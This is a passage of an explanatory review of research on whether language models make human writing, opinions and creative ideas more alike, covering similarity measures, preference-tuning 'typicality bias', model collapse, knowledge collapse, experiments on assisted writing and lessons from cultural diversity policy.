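# Whether language models make human expression more alike, and what cultural diversity policy can teach

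## What it means for writing, opinion or creative work to become more alike

In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) let some writers of eight-sentence stories ask GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, for a starting idea. Readers found these writers' stories more creative and enjoyable, on average, than stories by people who had worked alone. The stories written with GPT-4's help also resembled one another more, so someone reading them all would find less variety.

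Language models are programs trained on very large amounts of text to produce more of it. Assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are built on these models, and they draft, edit, make suggestions and answer questions for their users. Because a few models serve a great many people, researchers ask whether those people's work is becoming more alike. Collective diversity is how much the items in a pool of stories, essays or opinions differ from one another. Homogenization is a fall in that diversity, whether the individual items get better or worse. Both are properties of the pool, so neither can be detected from a single text. Governments have long dealt with a related worry, that films and music from a few large producers would crowd out local work, and their remedies may or may not work for assistants.

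### What narrows, and in whose work

Writing can become more alike in four ways, not necessarily all at once. Style is the choice of words, the structure of sentences and the phrases that join them. Content is the claims in a text and the reasons behind them. Opinion is the side an author takes and how firmly. Creative ideas are the things people invent, such as a plot, an image or a new use for a brick.

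Texts can become more alike in style while their content stays the same. Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, had language models polish texts that people had written before ChatGPT existed. The meaning barely changed, but the styles became more alike. Dong and Yakura (2026), in *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, found a similar difference between wording and ideas. They asked native and non-native speakers of English for metaphors, each with a short explanation. Some people worked alone, some received ideas from an AI, and some thought of their own metaphor and had the AI polish the explanation. Ideas from the AI made the metaphors more alike. Polishing had no detectable effect on how alike the metaphors were, but when the researchers included the explanations, polishing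 had increased similarity about as much as AI ideas had.

Diversity of opinion is also distinct from diversity of content. Opinion narrowed in a trial with 100 participants, where *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports a 70% change in essays' stance, from for or against to neutral, when people relied heavily on a model. But a debate can split evenly between two camps and still have little variety of content if everyone in each camp gives the same reason. *Argument Collapse* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026) compared human contributions to New York Times debates with essays by five AI models on the same questions. When asked for varied answers, the models divided between yes and no almost exactly as the humans had, but a typical model produced only about half of the distinct main arguments that the human contributors had made.

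It also matters whose work a study compares. Researchers can ask one model the same question fifty times and measure how much the answers repeat, or ask models from different companies and measure how similar their answers are. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) calls the first intra-model repetition and the second inter-model homogeneity. Neither test involves a human author. People who use a model bring their own prompts and tastes and can reject its suggestions, so the similarity of their finished work has to be measured separately.

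The literature often conflates the variety of models' own output with the variety of what people produce with their help. *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) describes the finding that human essays add more variety to a pool than GPT-4's own essays as "the same pattern" as Doshi and Hauser's result about people with AI help. *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) distinguishes the two and studies the population of users. Dong and Yakura also had models stand in for their participants, each playing a person with the same age, schooling and first language as a real one. Even with the most varied of the three models, the gap between the simulated pool and the unassisted human pool was three to four times as wide as the gap between real people with and without AI ideas. Using the models' own output to estimate the effect on people would therefore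 have badly overstated it.

On some tasks, a single model varies its approach from one run to the next. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) ran two AI agents twenty times each on whether immigration lowers public support for social policy, a question that 73 human research teams had already studied with the same data. OpenAI's Codex varied its methods about as much as the human teams did. Anthropic's Claude Code tried nearly three times as many statistical specifications as Codex. The number of specifications is only a rough guide to how much an agent's runs differed, but the study is evidence against a general rule that a model's runs all come out alike.

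### Measuring likeness

The commonest measure starts from an embedding, a list of numbers that a model computes from a text. The list fixes a direction in a space of many dimensions, and texts with similar meanings tend to get similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two directions is 1 when they coincide and 0 when they are at right angles. For a pool of n texts there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and

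mean pairwise cosine = (sum of the cosines of all pairs) ÷ (n(n − 1)/2).

Take three stories written without help and three written with it. The cosines here are invented.

| Pair of stories | Unassisted | Assisted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.42 | 0.61 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.36 | 0.49 |
| Sum | 1.08 | 1.65 |
| Mean (sum ÷ 3) | 0.36 | 0.55 |

The assisted stories are more alike. If one minus the mean serves as the measure of diversity, it has dropped from 0.64 to 0.45, or by about 30%. As Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, point out, the mean cosine is also one minus half the average squared distance between texts, provided every embedding has length 1. So the figure really is about spread. It is silent on the shape of the spread, though. Cosines of 0.95, 0.35 and 0.35 also average 0.55, and they would describe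 two near-copies and one story quite unlike them. (Doshi and Hauser used a close relative, the cosine between each story and the average of all the others in its condition.)

A cosine means little without a baseline. Jiang and colleagues drew 50 answers per model to each of 100 open-ended requests, and in 79% of cases one model's answers to the same request had an average cosine above 0.8. Answers to unrelated requests have cosines between 0.1 and 0.2, which makes 0.8 look extreme. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, replied that any two sensible answers to the same request share a topic, a language and a rough length. They took pairs of answers that express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, and found a typical cosine of 0.70 to 0.72. Measured against that baseline, the excess of very similar answers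 was much smaller, though it did not disappear. Neither team had a matched set of human answers, so their results cannot show whether models narrow human expression or reproduce a narrowness already in it. People have, for example, described time as a river since antiquity. Cosines also vary with the length of the texts, which distorts comparisons across years most.

Similarity of style can be measured more simply. Researchers score each text, for instance on the complexity of its writing, and compute the variance of the scores, which is the average squared distance from their mean. In the polishing experiment by Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, this variance fell by 21% to 50%, depending on the source of the texts and the model. Variance distinguishes a narrowing of the scores from a shift in their mean. If an assistant made everyone's prose more complex by the same amount, the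 mean would rise but the variance would not change.

Arguments need a measure that depends on what people actually claim. Kim and colleagues used a model as judge to decide which arguments in a debate substantially overlap, checked its decisions against human annotators, and then calculated the share of arguments that nobody else in the group had made. A large group offers more chances of a match than a small one, so they put groups on an equal footing by asking what would happen in a sample of m arguments. If a group has N arguments, and argument i overlaps with dᵢ of the others, then

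unique rate = average over all i of C(N − 1 − dᵢ, m − 1) ÷ C(N − 1, m − 1),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the chance that argument i, once in the sample, meets no match there. With five arguments, one match and a sample of three, it is C(3, 2) ÷ C(4, 2) = 3 ÷ 6, or one half.

Across 195 debates, the rate was 65.3% for human contributors and 3.4% for the five models when they received only the question. When asked whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness, all five models concluded that basic hygiene is good but the pursuit of total sterility is not. Two of the nine human contributors argued the same, while others wrote about religious purification or the cultural relativity of hygiene. The gap between people and models is striking, but the figures do not measure how much of it would carry over into essays that people wrote with a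 model's help.

### Variety within groups and between them

A single diversity number for a whole pool doesn't show where its variety lies. Schaeffer and colleagues illustrate this with an example from ecology, in which two forests have the same 50 species in the same numbers. Every small plot in the first forest contains all 50 species, while each plot in the second has only one, which differs from plot to plot. The forests are equally diverse overall, but someone walking through the second would see one kind of tree for a long time.

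For groups of equal size, variance splits exactly:

total variance = average within-group variance + variance of the group means.

This is because each text's difference from the overall mean is its difference from its group's mean plus that group's difference from the overall mean. When we square and average these differences, the cross terms cancel because the differences from each group's mean add up to zero. The identity holds for both single scores and embeddings.

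Suppose two communities have two writers each. The writers in the first average 12 and 16 words a sentence, and those in the second average 24 and 28. The community means are 14 and 26, and the overall mean is 20. The variance within each community is 4 and the variance between the community means is 36, so the total variance is 40. If an assistant teaches each community a house style, so that everyone in the first averages 14 words a sentence and everyone in the second averages 26, the total variance falls only to 36, even though writers in the same community no longer differ. If the assistant instead draws both communities towards a common norm, with writers at 18 and 22 in each, the differences within each community remain but the total variance falls to 4.

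The traditional tools of cultural policy affect these parts unequally. A content quota requires a minimum share of airtime, screen days or a catalogue to be domestic, regional or in a given language. The cultural exception is the position that cultural goods and services should stay outside trade liberalization or get different treatment within it. A subsidy is public money for making or distributing works that would otherwise find less funding or none. Quotas and trade exemptions are usually defined by country or language, so they can most directly protect differences between groups. A radio station can meet a quota for domestic songs by playing the same few all day, which keeps it distinct from foreign stations without adding variety at home. A subsidy could increase variety within the country if the fund picks unusual projects over safe ones. An assistant could have the opposite effect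 to a quota if it offered everyone everywhere the same wide range of suggestions, leaving plenty of variety inside each country and very little between countries.

### Monoculture, and why variety might matter

Concern about shared systems predates today's assistants. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) examines algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. The word "monoculture" comes from farming, where one pathogen can destroy a region's crop if every field holds the same plant. Likewise, lenders or employers who share an algorithm will fail together under conditions it handles badly.

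Kleinberg and Raghavan showed that sharing an algorithm can do harm even when nothing goes wrong. In their model, two firms each hire one candidate from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates privately or use a common algorithm that is more accurate than either firm's own judgment. The firms hire in random order, each taking the highest-ranked candidate still available on its list. If both use the algorithm, the second firm gets the runner-up on the shared list. If they rank separately and disagree about who is best, the second firm still gets its own first choice, which under the model's assumptions is worth more on average than a runner-up. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that for some algorithms, the gain in accuracy makes adoption the better choice for each firm whatever its rival does, but is too small to make up for the loss of independent rankings. Both firms then adopt the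 algorithm, and together they hire worse candidates than they would have by ranking privately.

*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) sets a limit on the total loss in a hiring market where employers share advice, and concludes that the risk to overall welfare there does not seem grave. Hiring is a loose analogy for writing, because novelists are not all looking for the same best plot in the way that employers are all looking for the same best candidate. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen, 2026) applies the idea to style. Writers in its model gain clarity and approval by conforming to a common norm but ignore the value of their distinctiveness to others, so they conform more than is best for the group. The model assumes that others value distinctiveness, and the paper grants that some convergence is useful because shared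 conventions make writing easier to follow. Epistemic monoculture is the broader condition in which most people draw their ideas, arguments and phrasing from the same few systems, and so share the same errors and omissions.

Shared errors are one reason to care about collective diversity. If everyone takes an answer from one source, no one has a different answer that would expose a mistake. In science, as Alizadeh and colleagues argue, competing methods test more of the ways a result could be wrong, though the freedom to choose a method also lets researchers pick the one that gives the conclusion they wanted. Answers must be independent, not just varied, to correct errors. When a question has a known answer, agreement is desirable.

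The argument from innovation is that people with different backgrounds look for ideas in different places, so together they give later inventors more to combine. Dong and Yakura found support for part of this argument. Without AI, non-native speakers of English produced a more varied pool of metaphors than native speakers did. They did not test whether a wider pool leads to more or better inventions, but took that claim from earlier research on teams.

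Losing distinctiveness may also matter to people as a loss of identity, even if no discoveries are lost. The way people write partly reflects their region, class, personality and state of mind. Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025), in *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought*, argue that assistants pull people towards the norms of English-speaking and well-off populations. If so, convergence mostly harms people who started furthest from those norms, and they stand to lose what distinguishes their group from others.

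Self-government depends more on content and opinion than on style. Citizens and legislators can weigh only the arguments they hear, and rare arguments are the most likely to be lost. When Kim and colleagues asked five models for varied essays and pooled the output, they recovered 98.1% of the arguments that several human contributors had made, but 67.8% of those that only one had made.

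## The view that shared models are narrowing human expression

In a March 2026 article in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*, Sourati and colleagues make the fullest case that shared models are narrowing what people write. They argue that assistants may shape "not only how we write but also how we think", and that variety in language, perspective and reasoning is at risk. Ways of reasoning differ between cultures as well as between people. Children of the Menominee, a Native American people, often group animals because they share a habitat or because one depends on another, while European-American children tend to group them by biological kind. Even if all its answers were correct, an assistant that always sorted animals by biological kind would favour one of these habits.

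People have worried about tools for thinking at least since Plato, who feared that writing would weaken memory. Sourati and colleagues think language models leave the user less to do than books, schools and search engines. Someone who learns a method from a book has to fit it to what they already know and apply it later, which makes it partly their own. A language model supplies the finished argument, including the wording. Models therefore, they argue, "subtly redefine what counts as credible speech, correct perspective, or even good reasoning". The researchers also concede that too much variety makes coordination harder, and that promoting a standard language can reduce bias against nonstandard dialects.

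The argument depends on a chain of causes. Training text over-represents some languages and outlooks. Models are rewarded for reproducing common patterns as they learn to predict that text. Preference tuning, which trains them to give answers that raters prefer, makes those patterns even more common. A few companies supply these models to much of the world, readers imitate what they read, and their writing becomes training text for later models. The evidence is much better for the early links than for the later ones.

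### How training narrows a model

Developers train models on many of the same collections of text, such as Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) gives this overlap, along with similar designs and tuning, as a likely reason models from different companies give similar answers. As for the skew in the text, Sourati and colleagues cite researchers who gave GPT-3.5, an early model behind ChatGPT, the World Values Survey and a questionnaire on morality 1,000 times. Its answers varied much less than those of people from different cultures and were closest to answers typical of Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic societies.

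A single model represents the world's population poorly, even with its randomness turned up, but telling a model to play a particular person causes other problems. When researchers asked a model what a person with impaired vision thinks about immigration, the response began with the speaker noting that they might not be able to observe the US-Mexican border.

Training a model to predict text need not make its output less varied. If 10% of writers compare time to a thief, a perfect predictor would make that comparison 10% of the time. Sourati and colleagues argue that real training smooths over rare patterns because it gives more weight to those that are frequent and easy to generalize. But Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verbalized Sampling* that base models, which have had only this prediction training, still produce varied text. They attribute much of the later narrowing to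 the preferences of the people who rate the models' answers.

### Typicality bias

Psychologists have found that people tend to like text that is familiar and easy to process. Zhang and colleagues call the resulting tilt in the ratings typicality bias, and they write the reward that an answer y earns in tuning as

reward(y) = quality(y) + α log p(y) + a term that is the same for all answers to the prompt.

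Here p(y) is the probability that the base model gives the answer, which serves as a measure of how typical it is, and α is the weight that raters put on typicality when quality is equal. Tuning then looks for new probabilities q(y) that maximize

average reward − β × KL(q, p).

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far q has moved from p, and β sets the penalty for moving. This problem has a standard solution:

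q(y) ∝ p(y) × exp(reward(y) ÷ β).

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so a term shared by all answers drops out. The typicality part of the reward contributes exp(α log p(y) ÷ β), which equals p(y) raised to the power α/β. Multiplying it by the p(y) already in the formula gives

q(y) ∝ p(y)^γ × exp(quality(y) ÷ β), where γ = 1 + α/β.

If several answers are equally good, they have the same quality factor, so their relative probabilities depend only on p(y)^γ. When α is positive, γ is greater than 1, which makes common answers more likely and rare ones less likely.

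Suppose γ is 2 and the base model gives one of two equally good answers 60% of the time and the other 40%. Squaring these probabilities gives 0.36 and 0.16, and dividing each by their sum, 0.52, shows that the tuned model gives the answers about 69% and 31% of the time. Rare answers lose far more. An answer that was 60 times less likely than the most likely one becomes 3,600 times less likely.

The algebra is sound, so the question is whether α is positive and how large it is. Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a dataset of rated answers, in which raters had marked both answers as equally correct. The answer that a base model found more probable tended to be rated more helpful, and the estimates of α were 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another. But equally correct answers can still differ in quality. If the more probable answers were also clearer, some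 of the estimated bias is a reasonable preference for clarity. The estimates also use log-probability per token (a word or piece of a word), whereas the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. They therefore can't be substituted directly into 1 + α/β, and the test supports the direction of the effect better than any particular exponent.

Jiang and colleagues found a related weakness in reward models, the programs that stand in for human raters during tuning. Twenty-five people rated each answer, and the programs' scores matched these ratings less well among answers that people considered about equally good, where a small bias can decide the outcome.

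Tuned models can lose variety. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that when a prompt required a random choice among equally likely options, more than 94% of calls returned the same option. According to *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026), research by Liu found that variety survived training on example answers but fell when developers tuned the model on preferences between answers. After preference tuning, for 40% to 79% of the questions in a test called TruthfulQA, all the model's answers had the same meaning. That range is weak evidence of harm because many of the test's factual questions have one right answer.

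Models may also narrow for reasons other than raters' taste. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* reports that Hamilton and Mimno traced one model's recurring story pattern, with a character called Elias and a lighthouse, to 3,053 stories in the data its developers had used after the first stage of training. In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues attribute the loss of variety to the hidden markers that set out a conversation for the model, and they found that it persisted even at high settings of randomness. Not every kind of further training narrows a model. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) shows that some models, on some tasks, are more varied than the data they should match.

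### How alike different models have become

If only one company's model were narrow, people could regain variety by using different assistants. Jiang and colleagues therefore compared pairs of different models' answers to the same requests and found average cosine similarities of 0.71 to 0.82. Asked to describe iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our". Two other models gave the same nine-word motto about success and wealth, though both came from the Qwen series and may well share training data.

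They also pooled 1,250 answers to each request, 50 from each of 25 models, and found that the 50 most similar answers came from about eight models on average. Schaeffer and colleagues calculated that this average would be one if no two models' answers overlapped, and about 22 if the answers did not depend on which model wrote them. No one has measured the equivalent number for independent authors. In Schaeffer and colleagues' own test with 15 newer models, 80.5% of 750 metaphors about time involved a river, but time was among the least varied of the twelve topics they had chosen in advance. Jiang and colleagues' data still showed some convergence, since pairs of answers to the same request had cosine similarities above 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs that expressed different ideas.

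Wenger and Kenett (2025) added the missing human comparison in *We're Different, We're the Same*, giving three creativity tests to 22 models and 102 people. *PNAS Nexus* published the paper in March 2026 as *Large language models are homogeneously creative*. In the Alternate Uses Task, participants list creative uses for an object such as a fork. In Forward Flow, they start from a given word and keep writing the next word that comes to mind. In the Divergent Association Task, they name ten words as unrelated as possible. For the main comparison, Wenger and Kenett used seven models from different companies. They measured the distance between answers as one minus cosine similarity, so a lower number means more similar answers.

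| Test | Average distance between models | Average distance between people |
|---|---|---|
| Alternate Uses Task | 0.459 | 0.738 |
| Forward Flow | 0.534 | 0.835 |
| Divergent Association Task | 0.665 | 0.819 |

Individually, the models were about as original as the people, scoring slightly higher on two tests and lower on Forward Flow. Their similarity went beyond phrasing, since the models were still closer together when Wenger and Kenett kept only one-word uses for the objects, with a distance of 0.708 against 0.850 for people. Telling the models to be as novel and bold as possible, and promising $200 for the highest score, raised the distance between them on the full task to 0.576. Five models from Meta's Llama family were on average hardly closer to one another than unrelated models were, so switching to another company's model may add little variety.

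These are strong results about default behaviour, but the models date from 2024 or earlier and received nearly identical instructions. The 102 people each drew on different life experiences, and someone using an assistant can include some of their own in the prompt.

In *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026) looked for a trend in 68 models from 12 companies, released between March 2023 and July 2026. They divided the release dates into nine periods and compared models from different companies within each period. On the Alternate Uses Task, the average distance fell from about 0.50 in the first period to below 0.40 in the last. On Infinity-Chat, a set of 100 open-ended requests that Jiang and colleagues drew from real conversations, it fell only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32, mostly since 2025. They repeated the analysis 1,000 times with different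 models representing each company, and the trend was downward every time on both sets.

The larger fall deserves some caution because it rests on ten objects, with one answer per model for each, and each embedding covers a model's whole list of uses. If newer models write longer lists, length alone could raise the cosine similarities. Patel and colleagues leave checks on length to later work. Infinity-Chat is closer to what people ask of assistants, and the models' answers to it have barely converged in three years.

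### From models to people, and back

People who use similar models may still produce different work, since two writers who receive the same ten plots may choose different ones. Experiments with assisted writers and studies of published text test more directly whether people's writing is similar.

The next link is plausible because so many people use these models. Patel and colleagues note that by July 2025, ChatGPT alone had more than 700 million weekly users, who sent over 2.5 billion messages a day. Many of them want ideas or finished prose. Of the open-ended requests that Jiang and colleagues collected, 58% asked for creative content and 15% for brainstorming. Sourati and colleagues cite research in which users often accepted a suggestion that seemed good enough instead of composing their own. They also cite memory studies showing that people who recall an event together come to remember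 the same details and forget those that nobody mentioned. They expect models to have this effect on millions of people at once, but they are extrapolating from small groups.

People who never use an assistant could still be affected if they imitate those who do. In *AI may be making us think and write more alike*, a University of Southern California news article, Grimmett quotes Sourati as saying that when many people nearby think and speak in a certain way, "I would feel a pressure to align with them". This is perhaps the weakest step in the argument, since any trend in general speech and writing has many possible causes.

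Concentration also gives a few companies influence over what people hear about. Sourati and colleagues warn that owners could steer perspectives for their own benefit, and mention a Qwen model that refused to answer politically sensitive questions. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) adds that steering doesn't require false claims, because the topics that stay prominent shape public attitudes and political agendas.

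Text written with assistants goes online, where developers gather training data for their next models. Sourati and colleagues write that this loop turns homogenization "from a passive bias into a structurally reinforced influence". Experiments suggest that the loop can harm models. Peterson (2024), in *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse*, summarizes work in which Shumailov and colleagues trained models on the output of earlier versions. Rare content disappeared first, and later versions could settle on a narrow range of output unlike the original data. In one example, a small model at first continued a passage about church towers sensibly, but by the ninth generation it was listing jackrabbits with tails of various colours.

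Chance alone can remove rare ideas. If one text in 100 contains an idea and the next model learns from only 100 texts, there is about a 37% chance (0.99^100) that none of them contains it. Real training sets are vastly larger, but they also contain far rarer ideas.

Preference tuning would speed up the loss. Suppose each model is trained only on its predecessor's output, and each round of tuning squares the probabilities. The 60/40 split then becomes 69/31, 84/16 and 96/4 in three generations. Now suppose half of the training text still comes from people who split 60/40. The tuned models then level off at 90/10, because averaging 90/10 with 60/40 gives training text at 75/25, and squaring turns that back into 90/10. Fresh human writing therefore limits the narrowing, but only if people have not themselves moved towards the answer the models give most often.

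Developers cannot protect that human share just by filtering out AI-written pages. *RAG Collapse* (2026) gives the example of a writer who asks ChatGPT for the best films of all time and then writes the article themselves. No detector would flag the article, even though the model chose the films. Writers who all relied on Google's top results had a similar effect, but such articles used to cost more to produce.

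### Knowledge collapse

People's knowledge can narrow even if no model trains on another's output. Peterson calls this knowledge collapse, a progressive narrowing of "the set of information available to humans". In an example from his paper, reported by the technology news site The Decoder, a user asks what causes inflation and the model answers "monetary policy". The model names a real cause but leaves out the others. Someone who keeps getting such answers may conclude that the omitted ideas have little value and stop looking for them.

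Peterson simulated a community whose members choose between paying full price for samples from the whole range of knowledge and buying cheaper ones from an AI system. Each member considers only their own payoff, although everyone else also benefits from what that member learns. Public belief is estimated from the 100 most recent samples. When the AI samples were 20% cheaper, public belief ended up 2.3 times further from the truth than when there was no discount. Peterson assumed that AI output clusters around the centre, so the 2.3 figure follows from that assumption and the prices and doesn't measure any real community. Members can also protect themselves, because some will pay for rare knowledge if they know how valuable it is.

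Other simulations suggest that the outcome depends heavily on whether people check what they copy. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) describes work by Collins and colleagues on a simulated population that can learn from an AI system, which follows the population's average. Easy copying left the population no better off overall unless people could notice that a copied answer had failed and work out a new one themselves.

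In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) present an economic model in which even accurate, well-tailored advice can do damage. People who work something out for themselves learn about their own situation and also add a little to the general knowledge that everyone shares. If an AI agent tells them what to do, they make less effort, and the shared knowledge stops growing and may even shrink until little of use is left. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) takes the risk seriously but objects that the result depends on how sharply people cut back their effort when AI is available, which Acemoglu and his colleagues did not measure. It also argues that the model's assumption that AI cannot create general knowledge itself is increasingly hard to sustain.

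## The view that the narrowing is limited or that assistants can add variety

Many researchers accept that models give similar answers but doubt that people's work must therefore become more alike. Jo and Raghavan (2026), in *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, call the homogenizing effect "neither fixed nor inevitable" and argue that it depends on how and why people use the tool. Others point to the history of writing, to experiments in which AI widened a pool of ideas, or to people who take care not to sound like a machine. Few writers hold all of these positions. Some of the arguments concern people using a standard chatbot for everyday reasons, while others show only that variety can survive when somebody has set up the task or the software to protect it.

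### Earlier writing technologies

The argument from history is that tools can standardize some features of writing while far more people begin to write. Mezeklieva (2026), in *Machine Speech, Human Speech*, a University of Amsterdam master's thesis, notes that scholars link the printing press to the standardization of Europe's vernacular languages, and the internet to new, brief and informal ways of writing. The newsletter writer kellywebbdavies, in *The Tower of B[A.I.]bel is a Flawed Building*, describes how compulsory schooling over the past 150 years spread literacy from a small elite to whole populations, but pushed them into one variety of English, the one that people in power used. Spelling had been looser before, and even Shakespeare's name was spelled several ways. kellywebbdavies criticizes this standardization, but the same history allows a more favourable reading, because many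 more kinds of people wrote about their experience as spelling became uniform.

In Fortune (2023), a linguistic anthropologist says that public arguments about language change are nothing new, and that chatbots reflect an unoriginality already present in human conversation. Heckman (2026), in *AI*, treats the technology as part of the long evolution of writing tools and sees new literary possibilities in it.

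Assistants do better in this comparison if they bring in writers who differ from those already writing. Dong and Yakura offer some support for this. They found that non-native speakers' metaphors were more varied than native speakers'. This difference survived when AI refined people's own ideas, but the researchers could no longer detect it when AI supplied the ideas. An assistant that only refines ideas could therefore add variety by helping more people write, while one that supplies the ideas may remove the variety those people would have added.

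Mezeklieva points out that earlier technologies stored, carried or corrected language, whereas models generate it. A dictionary, for example, settles how to spell a word but leaves the sentence to the writer. *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) contrasts the press, which makes identical copies, with a chatbot, which mostly rebuilds its answer each time and which people treat much as they would a knowledgeable person. The chatbot's answers can therefore vary, but users also have a reason to pick up its habits. Much of the historical growth in writers also came from schooling, which most people in rich countries already have. The growing range of authors under uniform spelling is therefore little evidence of what will happen with a tool that also composes the argument.

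### Rewards for originality

In many experiments on assisted writing, participants gain nothing by standing out, so they may take the first usable suggestion. Jo and Raghavan ran two randomized trials to see whether a reward for originality would change this. In the first, 200 people wrote stories of 250 to 350 words, and in the second, 400 people wrote pitches of 100 to 125 words for a digital camera. Half of the participants in each trial wrote alone. The other half had a chatbot beside the text editor and had to use it at least once, but could ignore what it wrote. Within each half, some people competed for bonuses that went only to the most original entries, while others could earn a bonus by meeting a quality standard, however many people met it.

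The chatbot's first full drafts were very similar to one another, and many of its stories began with some version of "I woke up in". Participants then changed them a good deal. By embedding measures, the first drafts were on average 43% more similar to one another than the finished texts. The assisted texts were still significantly more alike than the unassisted ones in 19 of 28 comparisons, which covered seven embedding measures, both kinds of reward and both trials.

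Rewarding originality made the assisted texts more varied, though the effect was clear only for the camera pitches, where the difference was significant on six of the seven measures. Most of the estimates for stories were in the same direction but too uncertain to rule out chance. Assisted writers who competed on originality still produced less varied texts than people working alone. Their texts scored somewhat lower on technical quality, but lower quality doesn't explain the added variety, because the pitches were also more varied than others with the same quality score.

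Much of the extra variety seems to have come from people's own editing. Jo and Raghavan traced short sequences of words in each finished text and measured the share that had first appeared in the chatbot's output. In the median pitch, that share was 87% when the bonus rewarded quality and 67% when it rewarded originality. Story writers who kept little of the chatbot's text produced work about as varied as that of people who wrote without a chatbot, though these writers may have been more distinctive to begin with.

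These results are better evidence of how much writers can vary their work than of how much they usually do. Most reports and emails are closer to the quality condition, because their writers aren't rewarded for originality. Participants with more experience of AI tended to rely on it more, which weakens the hope that practice will teach people to keep their own voice. The story writers also had up to five minutes to plan before they could use the chatbot, so they could choose their own plot first. Someone who asks an assistant for the plot, as in Doshi and Hauser's experiment, skips that step.

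Jo and Raghavan cite evidence that the surface features of college application essays have converged since language models came into wide use, even though applicants have a strong reason to stand out. It is an open question whether the stories applicants tell have also converged.

### Ideas that a group would have missed

People also copy one another, and ideas from a machine can interrupt that copying. In *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas*, Ashkinaze, Mendelsohn and colleagues (2024) asked 844 volunteers for creative uses for everyday objects such as a tire or a shoe. Each person first ranked a set of example ideas. In the control condition, these were the six most recent ideas from earlier participants, so ideas passed along chains of 20 people. Each chain started with examples from an older dataset. In the other conditions, a few or many of the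 examples came from ChatGPT, with or without a label identifying them as AI ideas.

Without AI, ideas grew more alike as a chain went on. The typical cosine distance between them, multiplied by 100, fell by 0.39 with each step. With many AI examples, the change per step was 0.53 to 0.57 higher, enough to cancel the decline. The whole pool of ideas was also more varied, by 0.31 with labels and 0.26 without, on a scale where 0 means no difference from the control condition and 1 means that every value exceeds every control value. However, the ideas were no more creative, and a few AI examples made little difference.

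Ashkinaze and colleagues suggest that the AI examples partly undo the convergence that comes from seeing what the last few people wrote. This may explain why Doshi and Hauser found the reverse, since their unassisted writers worked alone and the AI had no copying to interrupt. Ashkinaze and colleagues' finding is relevant to ordinary life because people constantly come across AI text they did not ask for. But these volunteers could not ask ChatGPT to do the task for them, and the study tested only single-idea answers and an early model, GPT-3.5.

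In *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025), Vuk, Sarasua and Gilardi of the University of Zurich built a bot that raises arguments a group has overlooked. They ran two chatroom experiments, with 1,786 and 2,611 participants, in which groups of four or five spent ten minutes discussing whether health care should use AI. After two, five and eight minutes, a language model compared the conversation with a list of arguments the researchers had drawn from a survey of 66 experts. The bot then picked a missing argument at random and asked whether the group had considered it.

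| Average number of distinct arguments per group | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| No bot | 14.7 | 15.4 |
| Bot as moderator | 16.2 | 17.4 |
| Bot as moderator, with an AI label | not tested | 16.6 |
| Bot as ordinary participant | 16.2 | 16.2 |

The increase was between 8% and 13% when the bot acted as moderator. When it posed as an ordinary participant in the second experiment, it had no detectable effect on how many arguments each person made. The bot put forward three arguments in each discussion, so a gain of one or two may come largely from people taking up those arguments. Vuk and colleagues also identified arguments by matching them to the experts' list, so they could not have detected whether the bot crowded out points that weren't on it. They counted arguments within each group, which would not show whether discussions became more alike by all drawing on the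 same list. In most of the second experiment's bot conditions, participants also felt that the discussion represented people's views less well.

The variety in those chatrooms came from 66 experts and a rule for using their answers. An assistant can instead help its user produce varied ideas. In *Partnering with Generative AI* (2025), people who worked with a model that asked them questions had more varied ideas after the exchange than before it, and more varied ideas than people who received a one-shot answer. Suggestions from the model narrowed people's ideas for using everyday objects but not their ideas for products. The paper concludes that homogenization is "an effect of interaction design" and not an inherent limit of the models.

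*Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* supports the same conclusion more cautiously. As more people adopted the same agent, their work improved and took less effort, but collective diversity fell. More varied agents and finer-grained interaction with them helped preserve diversity. These designs require more effort from the user, though, and a person in a hurry has little reason to choose an assistant that replies with questions.

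### Agents that vary their methods

AI coding agents provide better evidence of variety that nobody designed. Alizadeh and colleagues found that agents used varied methods across runs with the same neutral instructions. A statistical analysis involves dozens of choices about data and method, so chance differences may add up in a way they do not in a one-line metaphor.

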